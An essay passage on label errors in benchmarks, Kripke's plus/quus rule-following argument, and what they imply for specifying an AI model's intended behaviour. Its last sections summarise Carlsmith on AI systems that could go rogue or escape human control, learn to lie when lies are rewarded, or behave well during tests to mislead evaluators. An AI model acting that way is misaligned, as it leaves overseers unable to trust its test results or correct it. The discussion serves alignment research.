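The labels used to score a model can be wrong too. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for test examples whose labels conflicted with a model's confident predictions, and asked Mechanical Turk workers to check them. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. A classifier that identified every ImageNet picture correctly could therefore be marked wrong on several percent of them, and could score lower than one that had learned the annotators' habits.

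These are mostly errors by the standard of convention, since people who looked again rejected the label. The highest rate, about 10%, was for a collection of quick drawings from an online game, where the label is the word the player had to draw. If a player's attempt at a tiger looks like a potato, whether the label "tiger" is an error depends on whether the model is supposed to predict the word the player was given or what other people see in the drawing.

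### Plus and quus

Conventions and intentions seem to provide what training data lack, a standard that covers every input. Saul Kripke raised a doubt about this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using a function he called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so to be consistent she should answer 5. She can't refute this from her past sums. Even if she had worked out every sum of two numbers from 0 to 56, all 3,249 answers would fit both functions.

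Goodman's "grue" raised a doubt about which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic asks someone adding 68 and 57 what makes 125 the answer she herself meant. She never told herself in advance that 68 + 57 is 125. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's explanation: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples". She might reply that she learned a general rule, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. But her past counting is finite too, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

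In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means. Kripke does not endorse this conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*. He presents the argument as the one that struck him when reading Wittgenstein.

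For machine learning, the argument means that human usage is itself a finite set of examples. A developer who defines the correct completion as the one people intended assumes that those people's intention covers inputs they have never considered.

The dispositional reply is that what a person means depends on what she would say, including about sums she has never done. Before anyone asked her to add 68 and 57, it was already true that she would answer 125. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, finds it indisputable that actual use does not determine meaning. He treats Kripke's rejection of dispositions as more important and controversial.

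Kripke's first objection to the dispositional view of meaning is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, she will answer 115 for 68 + 57, and on the simple dispositional view 115 would be what she meant. What she would say also seems different from what she ought to say. A defender can appeal to what she would say with unlimited time and no errors, but it is hard to specify "no errors" without assuming that she meant addition.

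On Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke accepts that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus. He proposes instead that other people are entitled to say she means plus roughly when her answers agree with theirs. This explains how a teacher can correct a pupil. But the community has also done only finitely many sums, and a whole community can share a mistake. If correctness were only agreement, people who all forgot to carry would be right to answer 115. Some philosophers hold that meaning plus is a fact in its own right, which nobody can explain in terms of use or dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* calls this view non-reductionism. They may be right, but a developer could not measure such a fact.

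A developer can teach a model addition without refuting Kripke's sceptic, because nearly everyone would answer 125 to 68 + 57, or accept that answer after checking, and that is enough to label the example. The problems Kripke raises about dispositions matter in practice on inputs where people have no answer or would reliably give a wrong one.

### No settled view, and no way to check

People have not decided how to label some inputs. For example, a shop might send a newsletter to a customer who agreed to receive it six years ago and has forgotten. The customer may not know whether to call it spam, and may not have an opinion that more questions would reveal. If the developers need a label, someone has to choose one, and that choice extends the convention for what counts as spam. A model that predicted the other label before anyone chose did not make a mistake. Forcing annotators to answer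 would hide the lack of a settled answer, because the test set would contain a definite label whether or not people had decided.

In other cases a correct answer exists, but people cannot recognise it. Suppose reviewers approve programs that look sound, but some programs have flaws that no reviewer can find. If every approved program in the data works, the data fit both the rule "write programs that work" and the rule "write programs that reviewers approve". If some approved programs have hidden flaws, the data favour the second rule. More reviews of the same kind would not help, but running the programs might.

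In an essay on how to control the motivations of advanced AI systems, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that developers may be unable to judge a long series of complicated actions, or to tell whether a system is being honest. If they unknowingly reward lies, they may teach the system to lie. He adds that it is an open question which flaws in training lead to which kinds of dangerous behaviour, since a system that sometimes cheats on its tasks will not necessarily try to take over the world.

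### First reactions and reflection

One remedy is to use the judgement people would reach after careful thought. Careful thought usually improves answers about facts and arithmetic, as when someone first answers 115, then checks the carrying and corrects it to 125. It also improves judgements about conventions when the first reaction rested on a false belief about the object.

Reflecting on an intention can change it rather than reveal it. Suppose a user asks for a one-page summary, reads it, and decides that she wanted three pages. She may have discovered what she needed all along, or she may have formed a new wish after seeing the result. In the second case, the one-page summary was correct when she asked for it, and training on her final verdict would teach the model that the summary was wrong.

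People's answers also depend on what they are asked. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would choose for adversarial images, and did better than chance on most of them. The same people would presumably have answered differently for many of the images if asked what they showed, so researchers who collect human judgements of images have to decide which question to ask.

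What people would accept after reflection is also mostly hypothetical, because nobody has thought carefully about every input. Someone has to specify how long people reflect, what they know and which changes of mind count as corrections. Two people who start with the same reaction may also reach different views after reflection. Reflection therefore doesn't provide a correct answer for every input, but it is still a good reason to let annotators look twice.

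### When the first mistake is too costly

Sometimes people know how they want a model to behave but can't safely wait to see what it does. Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI system a real opportunity to go rogue, for example by escaping human control. Developers have to make the system behave well on such inputs by training and testing it on safe ones. If it then causes a full loss of control, they can't correct the mistake and try again. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

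Carlsmith thinks most of the behaviour in question, such as sabotage or harming people, would flagrantly violate any reasonable instructions. So the intended completion is mostly clear. But held-out data from safe inputs cannot distinguish a system that is always safe from one that is safe only while some condition holds, which Ebtekar and colleagues call "saferous".

This does not make the problem hopeless. Carlsmith points out that he can be confident his best friend would not kill him, even though the friend has never had the chance, and that engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. The system also only needs to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will meet. Behaving well once is some evidence that it will do so again, though each new kind of dangerous input is another first attempt.

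However, developers lack several things that make the friend easy to trust. They may be unable to produce the relevant inputs, such as those that would show how a system would behave if it were much more intelligent. As systems become more capable, fewer inputs are safe to test, because the systems have dangerous options in more situations. A system may also behave well during tests to mislead the people running them. Developers still understand little of how a system reaches its decisions.

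Carlsmith proposes testing systems on a very large variety of safe inputs, studying how their behaviour changes between kinds of safe input, and using methods that reveal some of their internal reasoning. Studying those changes is useful if behaviour changes in similar ways between safe and dangerous inputs. This is more plausible for a system that isn't trying to deceive its developers, so he wants to rule out such deception before relying on the tests.
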